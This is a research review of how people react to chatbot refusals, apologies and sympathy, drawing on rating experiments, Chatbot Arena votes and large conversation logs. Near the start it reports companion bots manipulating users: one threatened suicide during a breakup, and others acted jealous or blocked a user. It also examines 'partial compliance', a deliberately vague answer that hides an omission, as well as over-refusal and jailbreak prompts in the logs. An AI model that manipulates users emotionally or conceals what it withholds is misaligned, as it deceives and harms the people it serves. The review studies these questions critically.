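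The harshest plea came from a Character.ai companion that a user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. When she tired of his possessiveness and tried to break up, he threatened to kill himself. This frightened her, and she told Chen and Hiniker that she was scared to try such a relationship again. Her reaction is consistent with the Companiona ratings, which pointed to lost customers, but it is a single case. The interviews covered only 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so they can't show how often a plea makes someone stay or leave. They do suggest that the experiment's finding of no guilt effect may not hold for long-term users.

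The experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about refusals. The researchers scripted Jessie's complaints to keep people in the conversation, and Jessie wasn't refusing a request. The complaints drew more messages, but there was no request for them to change. If a chatbot told Dana that her cruel poem was distressing, she might well reply with a retort or a kind word, but we can't tell from these results what she would ask for next.

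A few long-term users changed more than the number of messages they sent. One woman's companion acted jealous when she mentioned her real boyfriend, so she began calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend", and the companion responded a little better. Another woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

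## Five ways of declining, rated by 480 people

Jessie complained but withheld nothing, and the tower robots complained while refusing. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusal without complaint, asking 480 people in the United States to rate four kinds of refusal as well as full answers.

One of the study's questions was "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?" The replies below are invented, but they follow the study's definitions:

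| Kind of reply | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct refusal | Declines, with no reason or alternative | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because outdoor fires can spread and hurt people." |
| Redirection | Declines, but offers something related | "I can't go into starting fires, but I can suggest ways to keep warm at a campsite." |
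| Partial compliance | Stays on the subject, leaves out the usable details and doesn't mention the omission | "People have made fire without matches for thousands of years, using friction, sparks or sunlight. Results depend on the conditions." |
| Full compliance | Answers the question | "On a sunny day, hold a magnifying glass over dry grass until the light shrinks to a point. When it smokes, blow gently." |

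Zheng and colleagues count everything except full compliance as a refusal. They added partial compliance to the list themselves, describing it as deliberately vague and as creating "an illusion of compliance".

### Campers and arsonists

Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, they picked two topics from a list of five and got a ready-made question on each, with an innocent motive to imagine for one and a malicious motive for the other. With the fire question, the innocent person was preparing for a camping trip, while the malicious one was planning a crime in a remote area and might need to burn the evidence. The question was the same either way, so a real chatbot couldn't have told the two people apart.

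For one group of participants, the chatbots answered the innocent questions in full and refused the malicious ones, and for the other group they did the reverse. Everyone saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind, or eight replies per person and 3,840 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

After each reply, people rated it on several scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages, worked out from the paper's regression results:

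| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethically appropriate | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

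Partial compliance clearly did best among the refusals. Zheng and colleagues write that it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal, but that figure compares increases over a full answer. Direct refusal raised frustration by 2.9 points over a full answer, and partial compliance raised it by 1.1. Total frustration was about a third lower with partial compliance than with direct refusal, at 3.4 compared with 5.2.

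The bottom row matches the results of an earlier study by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), *As an AI language model, I cannot*, from which Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their refusals. Wester and colleagues compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about things a model can't do and one about things its maker's policies restrict. People found the brief denial without a reason the most frustrating, and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked being diverted to something else. Redirection did less well with Zheng and colleagues' participants, who rated it about the same as an explained refusal but less transparent.

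### How much the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the form of the reply matters far more than the user's motive, whose effect they call negligible. The form accounted for 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the replies, and the motive for 0.04%.

The figure for motive is misleadingly small because it averages over refusals and full answers. A malicious motive should make a refusal look better and a full answer look worse, and these effects cancel out in an average. Adding up the terms of the paper's more detailed regression separates them. People who imagined a malicious motive rated a direct refusal 1.1 points more appropriate and half a point less frustrating than people who imagined an innocent one did. They rated a full answer 0.3 points less appropriate.

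Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this regression, that malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than innocent users did. They interpreted the terms one at a time, but one term records whether the reply suited the motive, which in this design follows automatically from the motive and the kind of reply. The terms overlap so completely that none means much alone. Added together, they show that people resented an open refusal less when they had a bad reason for asking.

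Their main conclusion still holds. On average, a full answer scored 2.4 points higher than a direct refusal for appropriateness and 3.5 points higher for satisfaction, and no effect of motive was that large. But the participants only had to imagine their motives, and some probably didn't try very hard. The questions were also innocuous, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", because the researchers needed ones that an innocent person could plausibly ask. A chatbot that refuses to answer these looks broken whatever the user's motive. So the experiment is good evidence about over-refusal, but weaker evidence about how people react when a chatbot declines an openly dangerous request.

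### Votes on real requests

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied requests that people had thought of themselves, using 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, each cast after a single message. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier was about 88% accurate on a test set.

An ordinary answer won 36% of its comparisons. A refusal on ethical grounds won 8%, and a technical refusal, where the model lacked the ability or information, won 16%. The rest were losses and ties. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% and technical ones won 13%.

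Pasch's categories can't show whether people hate being lectured, because "ethical" describes why the model refused, whether or not it gave the reason. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in answer to a question about hacking a computer. Visitors tended to prefer longer ethical refusals, with an increase of one standard deviation in length associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the request also did slightly better. A longer refusal may contain a reason, an alternative or just more words, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between them.

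Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech or advice on crime. It flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts. People are somewhat more forgiving when a refusal seems deserved, which fits the effect of motive in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The flagged prompts also produced more ties, though, perhaps because both models often refused, so the two win rates aren't strictly comparable.

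The 8% shows how rarely people prefer a refusal, but not how often a refusal angers them, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone felt.

### Disapproval, polite and otherwise

The best evidence on anger comes from *Polite But Boring?*, the experiment in which a chatbot questioned people's decisions. The 158 participants imagined situations such as having high blood pressure and being about to eat a large fast-food meal. When they told the chatbot their plan, it tried to dissuade them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version suggested an alternative. The third version let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase".

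On scales from 1 to 7, anger averaged 2.5 after the direct advice, 1.7 after the polite advice and 2.4 after the slip. People's sense that the message threatened their freedom averaged 2.8, 2.0 and 2.8. These are the two standard components of reactance, and both depended on the wording. Even after the direct advice, both averages were well below the middle of the scale, so most people were mildly irritated at worst.

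The slip ended in a suggestion as gentle as the polite one, yet it annoyed people as much as a direct order. Perhaps they minded the judgment more than the instruction. If that carries over to refusals, softening a refusal wouldn't help much once the user has seen the model express disapproval. It may not carry over, since this chatbot let people go ahead with their burger, and the burger was imaginary.

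### What models do instead

Zheng and colleagues then checked how often models use the kind of refusal that people rated best. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, two sets of questions. One was the set of 45 harmless-looking questions they had drawn on for the experiment. The other had 440 questions that look harmful but can be innocent in the right context. Each model got every question three times, once with no motive, once with an innocent motive and once with a malicious one.

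The models mostly answered in full, refused directly or refused with an explanation. They used partial compliance less often than the other refusals, and least often when the motive was malicious.

One possible reason lies in training, where a program called a reward model often scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. Zheng and colleagues had five public reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of reply. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals. When the motive was malicious, several of the reward models gave their highest scores to direct refusal, which people liked least.

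When a question looked harmless, most reward models favoured full and partial compliance if the user's motive was innocent, and direct and explained refusals if it was malicious. When a question looked harmful, two of the models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive. Zheng and colleagues think these scores partly explain why chatbots rarely use partial compliance. That is plausible, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't necessarily train with these reward models, and the study didn't test the explanation by training a chatbot with any of them.

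Whether the reward models were wrong is also debatable. If a user says they want to burn evidence, a trainer might well prefer a clear refusal to a vague paragraph about friction, even if the user would prefer the paragraph.

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues published more recent results in August 2026. The models they tested declined in 77% of cases, mostly on ethical grounds. The 23% of refusals that gave no reason came disproportionately from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 77% and 68%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

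So the form that people rate worst is becoming less common, and a disapproving explanation has largely replaced it. Li and colleagues found that refusals almost never contained hedging and rarely expressed agreement with any part of the request. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, a linguistic study of the moral language in refusals, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots' apologetic openings tended to lead into something with higher stakes. More recent models often leave out the apology too.

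They offer more help than a refusal that only gives a reason. In Li and colleagues' data, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% provided a substantial alternative.

### Whether to tell people that something is missing

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design principle and suggest that developers put more effort into writing thoughtful refusals than into detecting intent. Whether to follow this advice may depend on why people liked partial compliance. They may have liked getting some general information, or they may have been less annoyed because they didn't realise that the chatbot had refused.

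The study's own results give some support to the second explanation. Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose, and partial compliance scored 4.4, slightly above the 4.3 for an explained refusal. But partial compliance hides the fact that the chatbot is withholding something, while an explained refusal tells the user this and gives the reason. Participants' impression of transparency must therefore have been partly wrong.

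The effect of motive points the same way. When people imagined a malicious motive, they found a direct refusal 1.1 points more appropriate, an explained refusal 0.6 points more and redirection 0.3 points more. They found partial compliance 0.2 points less appropriate, much like a full answer. A difference of 0.2 could be chance, but people seem to have judged partial compliance as an answer, which a malicious person shouldn't get, rather than as a refusal.

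Participants did notice that partial compliance gave them less than a full answer. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, they rated partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer and a direct refusal 4.2 points below. But a vague answer can also come from a chatbot that doesn't know much, and nobody asked participants whether they thought the chatbot was holding back or didn't know more.

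There is still a reasonable case for sparing people the annoyance. Most people who get an ethical refusal seem to be asking for something fairly harmless, judging by Pasch's 30%, and a chatbot that answers vaguely doesn't accuse them of anything and gives them a little of what they wanted. People are often vague with each other too, and Zheng and colleagues cite research on politeness that treats vagueness as a way of protecting a relationship. Annoyed users may also leave for a chatbot with fewer restrictions. Willingness to use the chatbot again was 2.5 after a direct refusal and 4.3 after partial compliance. Vagueness also keeps people with bad intentions from learning where the limit is.

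The first reason to tell users that a chatbot is declining is that they can then do something about it. The camper who gets an open refusal can explain about the camping trip or look in a book. The camper who gets a pleasant paragraph about friction and sparks is in the same position as Dana with her mild poem, and may not learn that the answer was incomplete until he needs a fire. This matters more with medical questions, because someone who asks how much of a painkiller is safe and gets only general remarks might conclude that there is no definite limit.

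Concealment could also damage trust in other answers, because users who learn that a chatbot sometimes leaves things out on purpose have to wonder about every vague reply, including the honest ones. Ratings collected seconds after a single reply can't measure that damage or show whether people would approve of partial compliance if they understood it. The researchers could have told participants which reply was deliberately incomplete and asked them to rate it again. Without that step, the high ratings are weak evidence that people want chatbots to withhold information without telling them.

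A newer experiment shows that satisfaction can be a badly misleading measure here. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people evaluated a chatbot's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. Some replies were correct, and some contained false information that the researchers had planted. In four of the five groups, the chatbot also refused to answer some questions, supposedly because it lacked reliable information. People were most satisfied with the correct answers but more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

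A company that followed these ratings would have its chatbot make things up when it didn't know the answer. Hardly anyone would defend that, so a satisfaction score can't justify a chatbot concealing that it has only partly complied, either. The refusals in this experiment had nothing to do with safety, but users probably also prefer getting something over nothing when a chatbot refuses for safety reasons. Nahar and colleagues also found that explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent, so a chatbot that refuses constantly can't rely on good explanations to satisfy users.

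One compromise is to give the general information and say that some details are missing. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. The closest strategy they tested was redirection, which scored much lower on satisfaction than partial compliance (2.8 against 4.1). But redirection also moved people away from their subject, so honesty may not be the reason for its low score.

Pasch's data are more encouraging. In 1,235 answers, a model raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task anyway. These answers won 38% of their comparisons. Against ordinary answers they won 27%, while ethical refusals won only 4%. After Pasch adjusted for differences between models and answers, mentioning a concern lowered the win rate by about 7 percentage points, and refusing outright lowered it by about 37. Many of these answers probably left out little or nothing, so an openly incomplete one would do worse.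 But visitors evidently minded not getting help much more than they minded hearing a concern.

OpenAI researchers proposed a similar approach in 2025, called safe completions. Li and colleagues describe it as addressing the user's underlying need without providing the harmful details, instead of refusing outright. They count the 39% of refusals that supplied an alternative as examples. A safe completion that doesn't disclose what it omits is a form of partial compliance. Most models in Li and colleagues' data were open about declining, since 90% of refusals included an explicit statement that the model wouldn't do what the user had asked.

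That seems the better policy. There is good evidence that people like general information, but only thin evidence that they need to be deceived about the rest. A developer could settle the question fairly easily by repeating Zheng and colleagues' experiment with one more reply, identical to partial compliance except for a sentence admitting the omission. If its ratings stayed close to 4, developers would have little reason to hide the omission.

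### No chance to answer back

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people read one reply, rated it and went on to the next question. Those who rated their frustration at 6 couldn't argue, explain themselves or ask again. The chats in *Polite But Boring?* ended with the chatbot's advice, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to ask follow-up questions. Pasch left out the roughly one in seven conversations that went beyond a single message, partly because they might contain attempts to get round a refusal. That was sensible for a study of preferences, but it excluded the conversations in which people persist.

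Users who report less frustration aren't necessarily less persistent. A person who gets a vague paragraph about making fire may be content with it and ask, "Which kind of wood works best?" without realizing that the chatbot had deliberately withheld that information. The refusal users like best could therefore lead to the most repeated requests, though it would take conversation logs to show this.

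Politeness may have the same limitation. *Polite But Boring?* cites research by Johnson and colleagues on people refusing requests from friends. Words such as "could" and "may" made the refusals seem more polite, but they didn't necessarily stop the friends from asking again.

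## Hostile messages after refusals and apologies in 777,000 conversations

In ordinary conversations people can answer back, and some do so rudely. Fanqi Zeng, Sadid Hasan and Chaocheng He looked for such rudeness in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (September 2026), using every English conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log from the Chatbot Arena website. These 777,453 conversations with 25 models contain about 1.5 million user messages and as many replies.

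### Two detectors that rarely agree

The first detector is a lexicon of 92 search patterns. Some match swearing, insults, threats or hatred of social groups. Others match pressure on the model, such as impatient demands, false claims of authority and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules). The rest match pushy requests for sexual content.

The second detector is OpenAI's moderation tool, which Pasch also used. The log includes the tool's labels, and Zeng and colleagues mainly used those for harassment and hate.

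The lexicon flagged 31,755 user messages and the moderation tool flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were flagged by both. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The lexicon and the moderation tool flag different messages because they detect different things. The tool rates how toxic a text is, whoever its target is. It might well flag Dana's request for a cruel poem about her former partner, however politely she asked. If she then wrote "just answer the question", the lexicon would flag that message and the tool almost certainly wouldn't. In a sample of 223 messages that only the tool had flagged, 8% were attacks on the model. Most of the others were requests for toxic text, such as a racist joke.

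### How 5% became 0.90%

At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, including those the moderation tool labeled as sexual or violent. Counting only the harassment and hate labels from that tool lowers the share to 3.00%, and accounting for how often the detectors were right lowers it to 0.90%. The narrower definition therefore explains nearly half of the total drop.

For that check, Claude Opus 4.8 read samples of the flagged messages. It counted a lexicon match as genuine if the user was addressing the assistant that way, and not quoting someone, writing fiction or pasting in code. It accepted 82% of the jailbreak matches, 30% of the insults, 12% of the swearing and 1% of the group hatred. Many of the messages flagged as demands were harmless requests for a yes-or-no answer.

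Multiplying the number of flagged messages by the share that were genuine gives the final estimate:

| Flagged by | Messages | Share genuine | Estimated genuine messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Moderation tool only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,500 |

What Zeng and colleagues call mistreatment makes up 0.90% of all user messages, but much of it isn't anger. The same multiplication for each category in the lexicon gives about 0.35% of messages for jailbreaks, 0.32% for sexual requests, and only about 0.13%, or roughly one message in 800, for swearing, insults and threats combined.

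The estimate could also be too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment. The sample is too small to generalize from and came from only one part of the log, but if the same share held throughout, missed cases would outnumber detected ones by more than ten to one. All four cases were solicitation or role-play pressure, so they are weak evidence of how often people lose their temper.

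These figures are shares of messages, and the share of people who are ever hostile is bound to be higher. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Both findings could be right, since a person who insults a chatbot once may also send it hundreds of civil messages.

### What came before the hostile messages

Zeng and colleagues then checked whether users responded with hostility to each of the 721,020 chatbot replies that received an answer. They used lists of phrases to identify refusals and apologies. "I'm not able to" counted as a refusal, even when the model was only describing something it couldn't do, while "I apologize" and "I was wrong" counted as apologies. "I'm sorry, but I can't" counted as both. In samples of 60 replies each, 77% of the replies labeled as refusals and 88% of those labeled as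 apologies were genuine.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20 people in 100 swear, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds are twice as high in the first group. Because hostility is rare here, doubling the odds almost doubles the chance.

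Longer replies, for example, might get fewer hostile answers whether or not they contain an apology. To separate such influences, the researchers used logistic regression, a method that estimates the odds ratio for one feature while holding others constant. They held constant the length of the reply, its position in the conversation, the length of the conversation, and whether the reply hedged. The figures for apologies also allow for refusals, and the reverse. The table shows how many times as high the odds of a hostile next message were:

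| | After a refusal | After an apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon | 1.97 | 1.56 |
| Lexicon, allowing for earlier hostility | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| Moderation tool | 1.84 | 2.19 |
| Moderation tool, allowing for earlier hostility | 1.60 | 1.64 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. Refusals are more strongly linked to hostility than apologies when it is measured with the lexicon, but apologies have an equal or stronger link when it is measured with the moderation tool, so there is no firm ranking. If the two effects multiply, as the regression assumes, the odds of a hostile message by the lexicon's measure would be about three times as high after "I'm sorry, but I can't" as after a reply that neither apologised nor refused.

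The second and fourth rows matter because hostile users tend to stay hostile. The odds that a message matched the lexicon were about 27 times as high if the user's previous message had matched it. A visitor who sends a jailbreak, gets a refusal and sends another jailbreak may have planned both before the refusal. Adjusting for the earlier message removes much of this problem, along with about half of the lexicon's link with apologies. The adjustment may remove slightly too much, since an earlier refusal could have provoked the earlier hostility.

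### Fifteen in a thousand

In raw counts, a message matching the lexicon followed 3.16% of the 59,300 replies with an apology and 1.66% of the replies without one, a difference of 15 hostile messages per thousand replies. Using the messages flagged by the moderation tool instead, the difference is 11 per thousand.

Before any adjustment, the difference is fifteen more flagged messages per thousand apologies. An odds ratio of 1.56 would mean about nine more, and 1.25 would mean about four. These counts include the lexicon's many false alarms. Apologies were uncommon, so about 85% of the flagged messages in this comparison came after a reply with no apology.

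The paper gives no such counts for refusals, but its unadjusted odds ratio of 2.17 for refusals implies that fewer than 4% of users' replies to them contained a phrase from the lexicon.

The lexicon includes demands such as "stop apologizing" and "don't say sorry", which people have little reason to write unless the model has just apologised, so some of the link with apologies is built into the detector. This flaw can't explain the result, though. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis without the three least accurate categories, including demands, the odds ratio for apologies rose slightly, to 1.69. The moderation tool, which doesn't use the lexicon, also found a link.

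A more serious problem is that the detectors count too much as hostile after a refusal. The paper in one place calls the outcome emotional hostility, but its rates fit only the whole lexicon, which includes jailbreaks and sexual requests. A visitor who calmly repeats a refused request for an erotic story can therefore count as hostile. The moderation tool has the same weakness, because most of what it flags is requests for toxic text. Since the paper doesn't separate insults from repeated requests after a refusal, the 1.97 mixes people who got angry with people who just asked again.

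### Coercion at the start, swearing later on

Pressure on the model and emotional hostility follow different courses over a conversation. The table shows the share of user messages that matched each part of the lexicon:

| | First message | Second message | Twelfth message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks, demands and false authority | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Swearing, insults, threats and group hatred | 0.84% | 0.77% | 1.25% |

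Zeng and colleagues explain the first row by saying that many visitors arrive with a jailbreak ready to paste in. Repetition in the log supports this. The 6,403 messages that the lexicon flagged as jailbreaks contain only 2,199 different texts, and one template appears 191 times. Someone who opens with a copied jailbreak may expect a refusal but can't be reacting to one in that conversation.

The second row looks like growing frustration, but the same pattern could appear if calm users left early and only bad-tempered ones reached a twelfth message. To rule this out, the researchers followed only conversations with at least twelve user messages. Emotional hostility rose in those too, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth.

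But nearly nine in ten of the matches in that row are swear words, and only 12% of the swearing matches in the accuracy check were aimed at the assistant. Many of the others came from fiction or role-play. If long conversations contain more stories with characters who swear, the rate would rise without users getting angrier. The researchers didn't check whether the lexicon's accuracy changes over a conversation, so a build-up of insults and threats is plausible but not well established.

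### Why apologetic models received less hostility

User hostility varied widely between models. The moderation tool flagged a user for harassment or hate in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1, an early Anthropic model, and in 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. The rate for FastChat-T5 was about thirteen times as high, but the models' behavior may not explain the whole difference.

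A model can't have provoked anyone before it replies, yet the flagged share of messages varied more between models for opening messages than for later ones. It ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for opening messages, a 36-fold difference, and from 0.34% to 2.26% for later messages, less than sevenfold. The 36-fold figure is unreliable because the lowest rate is based on six messages, but the rates for opening messages still differed fifteenfold after Zeng and colleagues removed duplicated prompts. Most of the variation between models therefore comes from who uses them or what people choose to try on them. Given what the moderation tool detects, many of these users probably wanted toxic text and picked a model they expected to produce it.

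Models that apologised more often also received less hostility in the messages after their replies. The correlation across 24 models was −0.47, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This seems to contradict the finding that an apology tends to precede more hostility, but both can be true. Here is an invented example with two models:

| | Replies that apologise | Hostility after an apology | Hostility after other replies | Hostility overall |
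| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Model B | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2.1% |

With either model, an apology doubles the chance that the next message is hostile. Yet Model A apologises twice as often as Model B and gets about half the hostility, because its users are calmer or its answers are better. Someone who saw only the first and last columns might recommend more apologies. This mistake, drawing conclusions about individual exchanges from group averages, is called the ecological fallacy.

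In the real data, the link within conversations was fairly consistent across models. Zeng and colleagues analysed 23 models separately and found that an apology raised the odds of hostility for 20 of them, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

The researchers suggest that models with more training to please people apologise more, attract calmer users and frustrate them less. Their figures give little support to the idea that these models attract calmer users. If they did, users' opening messages to the more apologetic models should be less hostile, but the correlation between apologies and hostility in opening messages was practically zero (0.05). With only 24 models, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Still, better answers seem a more likely explanation than calmer users.

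### Whether refusals cause the hostility

An alternative explanation is that certain requests lead to both the refusal and the anger. Users who want something forbidden are more likely to get a refusal and may also be ruder to begin with. Hard questions could similarly lead to both apologies and anger, since the model makes mistakes and apologizes after an already irritated user points them out. The control for earlier hostility accounts for this irritation only if the detector flagged the user's message, and it wouldn't flag a message like "that's still wrong".

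Zeng and colleagues tested part of this explanation. When they left out every reply that counted as a refusal, the odds ratio for apologies was 1.62. They also left out every conversation containing a jailbreak, and the ratio was 1.52. So neither refusals nor jailbreaks explain the apology result, although their phrase list will have missed some refusals. They report no such tests for the refusal result. Kireyev's method of comparing near-identical prompts would deal with the problem much better.

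To explain the apology result, the researchers favour the idea that companies trained models to please people, so the models learned to offer a short apology instead of a correction, which annoys users further. In a sample of 60 replies, 57% of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer. That fits the explanation, but the sample was small, and the researchers didn't check whether these apologies drew more hostility than apologies that came with a proper answer. The link between apologies and hostility was also no stronger for models that apologised more, and it was among the strongest for Dolly, the model that apologised least.

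The setting also limits how far the refusal result generalizes, since many visitors came to the site to test models. The log doesn't identify users, so a few determined visitors could account for many of the hostile messages.

About 70% of the conversations contain a single user message, so the results can't show how those users reacted to the reply. If irritated people are especially likely to leave, the results undercount them. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of ChatGPT conversations, found that expressions of irritation were among the strongest signs that a user was about to stop. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked the chatbot to compare two pages of a colouring book. It declined because it couldn't see the images, and the student replied "dumbass" and left. Another student reworded a declined request and carried on.

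Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, wrote 53% of the replies. Li and colleagues found that newer models apologise far less when they refuse, so the finding about apologies may apply less to refusals now, though it could still hold when a model apologises for a mistake.

Zeng and colleagues suggest repeating the work on logs of everyday use, such as WildChat. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, which is plenty. Using WildChat would help with the problem of visitors who came to test models, but not with the age of the models, since its conversations are nearly as old. Neither log is enough to establish cause. Somebody would have to add or remove apologies at random and see what users write next.

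### When a chatbot sympathises

Experiments on customer service come close to that test, although they mostly vary sympathy, not apologies. *Bots with Empathy*, by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang in MIS Quarterly, reports three experiments on how customers respond when a chatbot acknowledges and mirrors their negative feelings. At least one used a live language model. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), the sympathetic messages often provoked reactance. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. They also thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service.

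The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) adds that the same sympathy still helped when it came from a human employee, so the customers probably weren't just too angry for kind words to work. The university's accounts don't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it's hard to tell how much worse a chatbot's sympathy makes things.

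An earlier paper by the same team, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022), distinguished sympathy about a bad purchase from sympathy about the chatbot's own failure. The team expected the first to make the chatbot seem warmer and the second to make it seem less competent, and their laboratory experiments gave what they call suggestive evidence for both. The second kind resembles the apologies in the conversation log, where a model says sorry for a wrong answer.

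Other experiments found the opposite. In *No Hard Feelings*, people used a voice assistant to try to resolve a service problem. Those whose assistant expressed empathy were more satisfied and less verbally aggressive than those whose assistant didn't, and the benefit was greater when the service failed. The study's measure of aggression towards the machine is closer to what Zeng and colleagues counted than a satisfaction score is. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment by Li and Margaret Shih in which more than 1,200 people used a chatbot. Those whose chatbot acknowledged their feelings reported less anger than those whose chatbot didn't, although sympathy from a human worked better.

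The results may differ because people were angry about different things. Li and Shih studied tension at work, which wasn't the chatbot's fault, so sympathy didn't remind anyone of its failings. But that can't explain *No Hard Feelings*, where empathy helped most after the service had failed. Perhaps sympathy is more convincing when spoken. Participants in that study attributed more of a mind to the empathetic assistant, whereas Han and colleagues' customers seem to have resented the suggestion that a chatbot had one. The evidence so far doesn't show whether sympathetic chatbots generally calm people or annoy them.

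Solving the user's problem may matter more than the chatbot's tone. *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (American Marketing Association, 2021) describes experiments in which people whose problem went unsolved thought worse of the company if the chatbot had seemed human. When the chatbot solved the problem, seeming human made no difference. People expected more of a humanlike chatbot, and telling angry customers beforehand not to expect too much softened their reaction.

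Zeng and colleagues similarly advise that when a model apologises without giving an answer, its makers should improve the answer instead of having it apologise again. Their data don't prove that this would reduce hostility, but a better answer would help the user even if it didn't. The advice is less useful for deliberate refusals, where the model could answer but its makers don't want it to.

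## Who leaves and who tries again after a refusal

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, hostile messages were more common after the model apologised, but difficult requests may have caused both. Studies of refusals have the same problem. Kireyev found a good way to avoid it, but used a cruder outcome, whether the user writes again at all.

### The same request, refused and answered

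In 2023 somebody on the Chatbot Arena website asked Vicuna-13b for a speech that gangsters might give to their younger brothers, "a little more violent". Another logged conversation opens with the same words. The model refused in one conversation, which ended there, and wrote the speech in the other, which continued.

A single pair of conversations proves very little, because people stop writing for many reasons. But the request was the same in both, so chance largely decided which one got the refusal, much as in a randomized experiment. If conversations with a refusal end sooner across thousands of such pairs, the refusal is probably the cause.

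Kireyev applied this idea to 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a later, larger release of WildChat. Kireyev used a language model to identify whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal, then measured whether the user sent a second message. The analysis covers only opening messages that scored above 0.01 for risk on OpenAI's moderation tool. Most harmless requests score close to zero, but the threshold is low enough to include a multiple-choice question about a facial nerve.

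### Allowing for what people asked

Vicuna-13b refused 537 risky requests, but Kireyev could form only 61 pairs of near-identical requests in which one was refused and the other answered. The main estimate therefore uses every risky conversation and applies augmented inverse-propensity weighting to adjust for what people asked.

Kireyev works through the calculation for one conversation. A user asked GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's November 2023 model, for an episode based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The same prompt appears ten times in the data, and the model refused it nine times.

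One prediction program used the prompt's content and risk score to estimate a 56% chance of a refusal. Another estimated a 29% chance that the user would have written again after an answer. This user got a refusal and never wrote again, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 29 percentage points.

The second program's predictions may be too high, so Kireyev also checked them against conversations in which the model did answer. Those conversations count for more if the model had been likely to refuse. The one time GPT-4 Turbo wrote the *Encanto* episode, the program had predicted a 37% chance of another message, and none came. That suggests its predictions for such prompts are too high, and it pulls the estimate back by about 37 points. Kireyev added up the shortfalls and corrections from all 36,410 conversations with this model and divided the total by the number of refusals, which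 gave a loss of 13.4 points.

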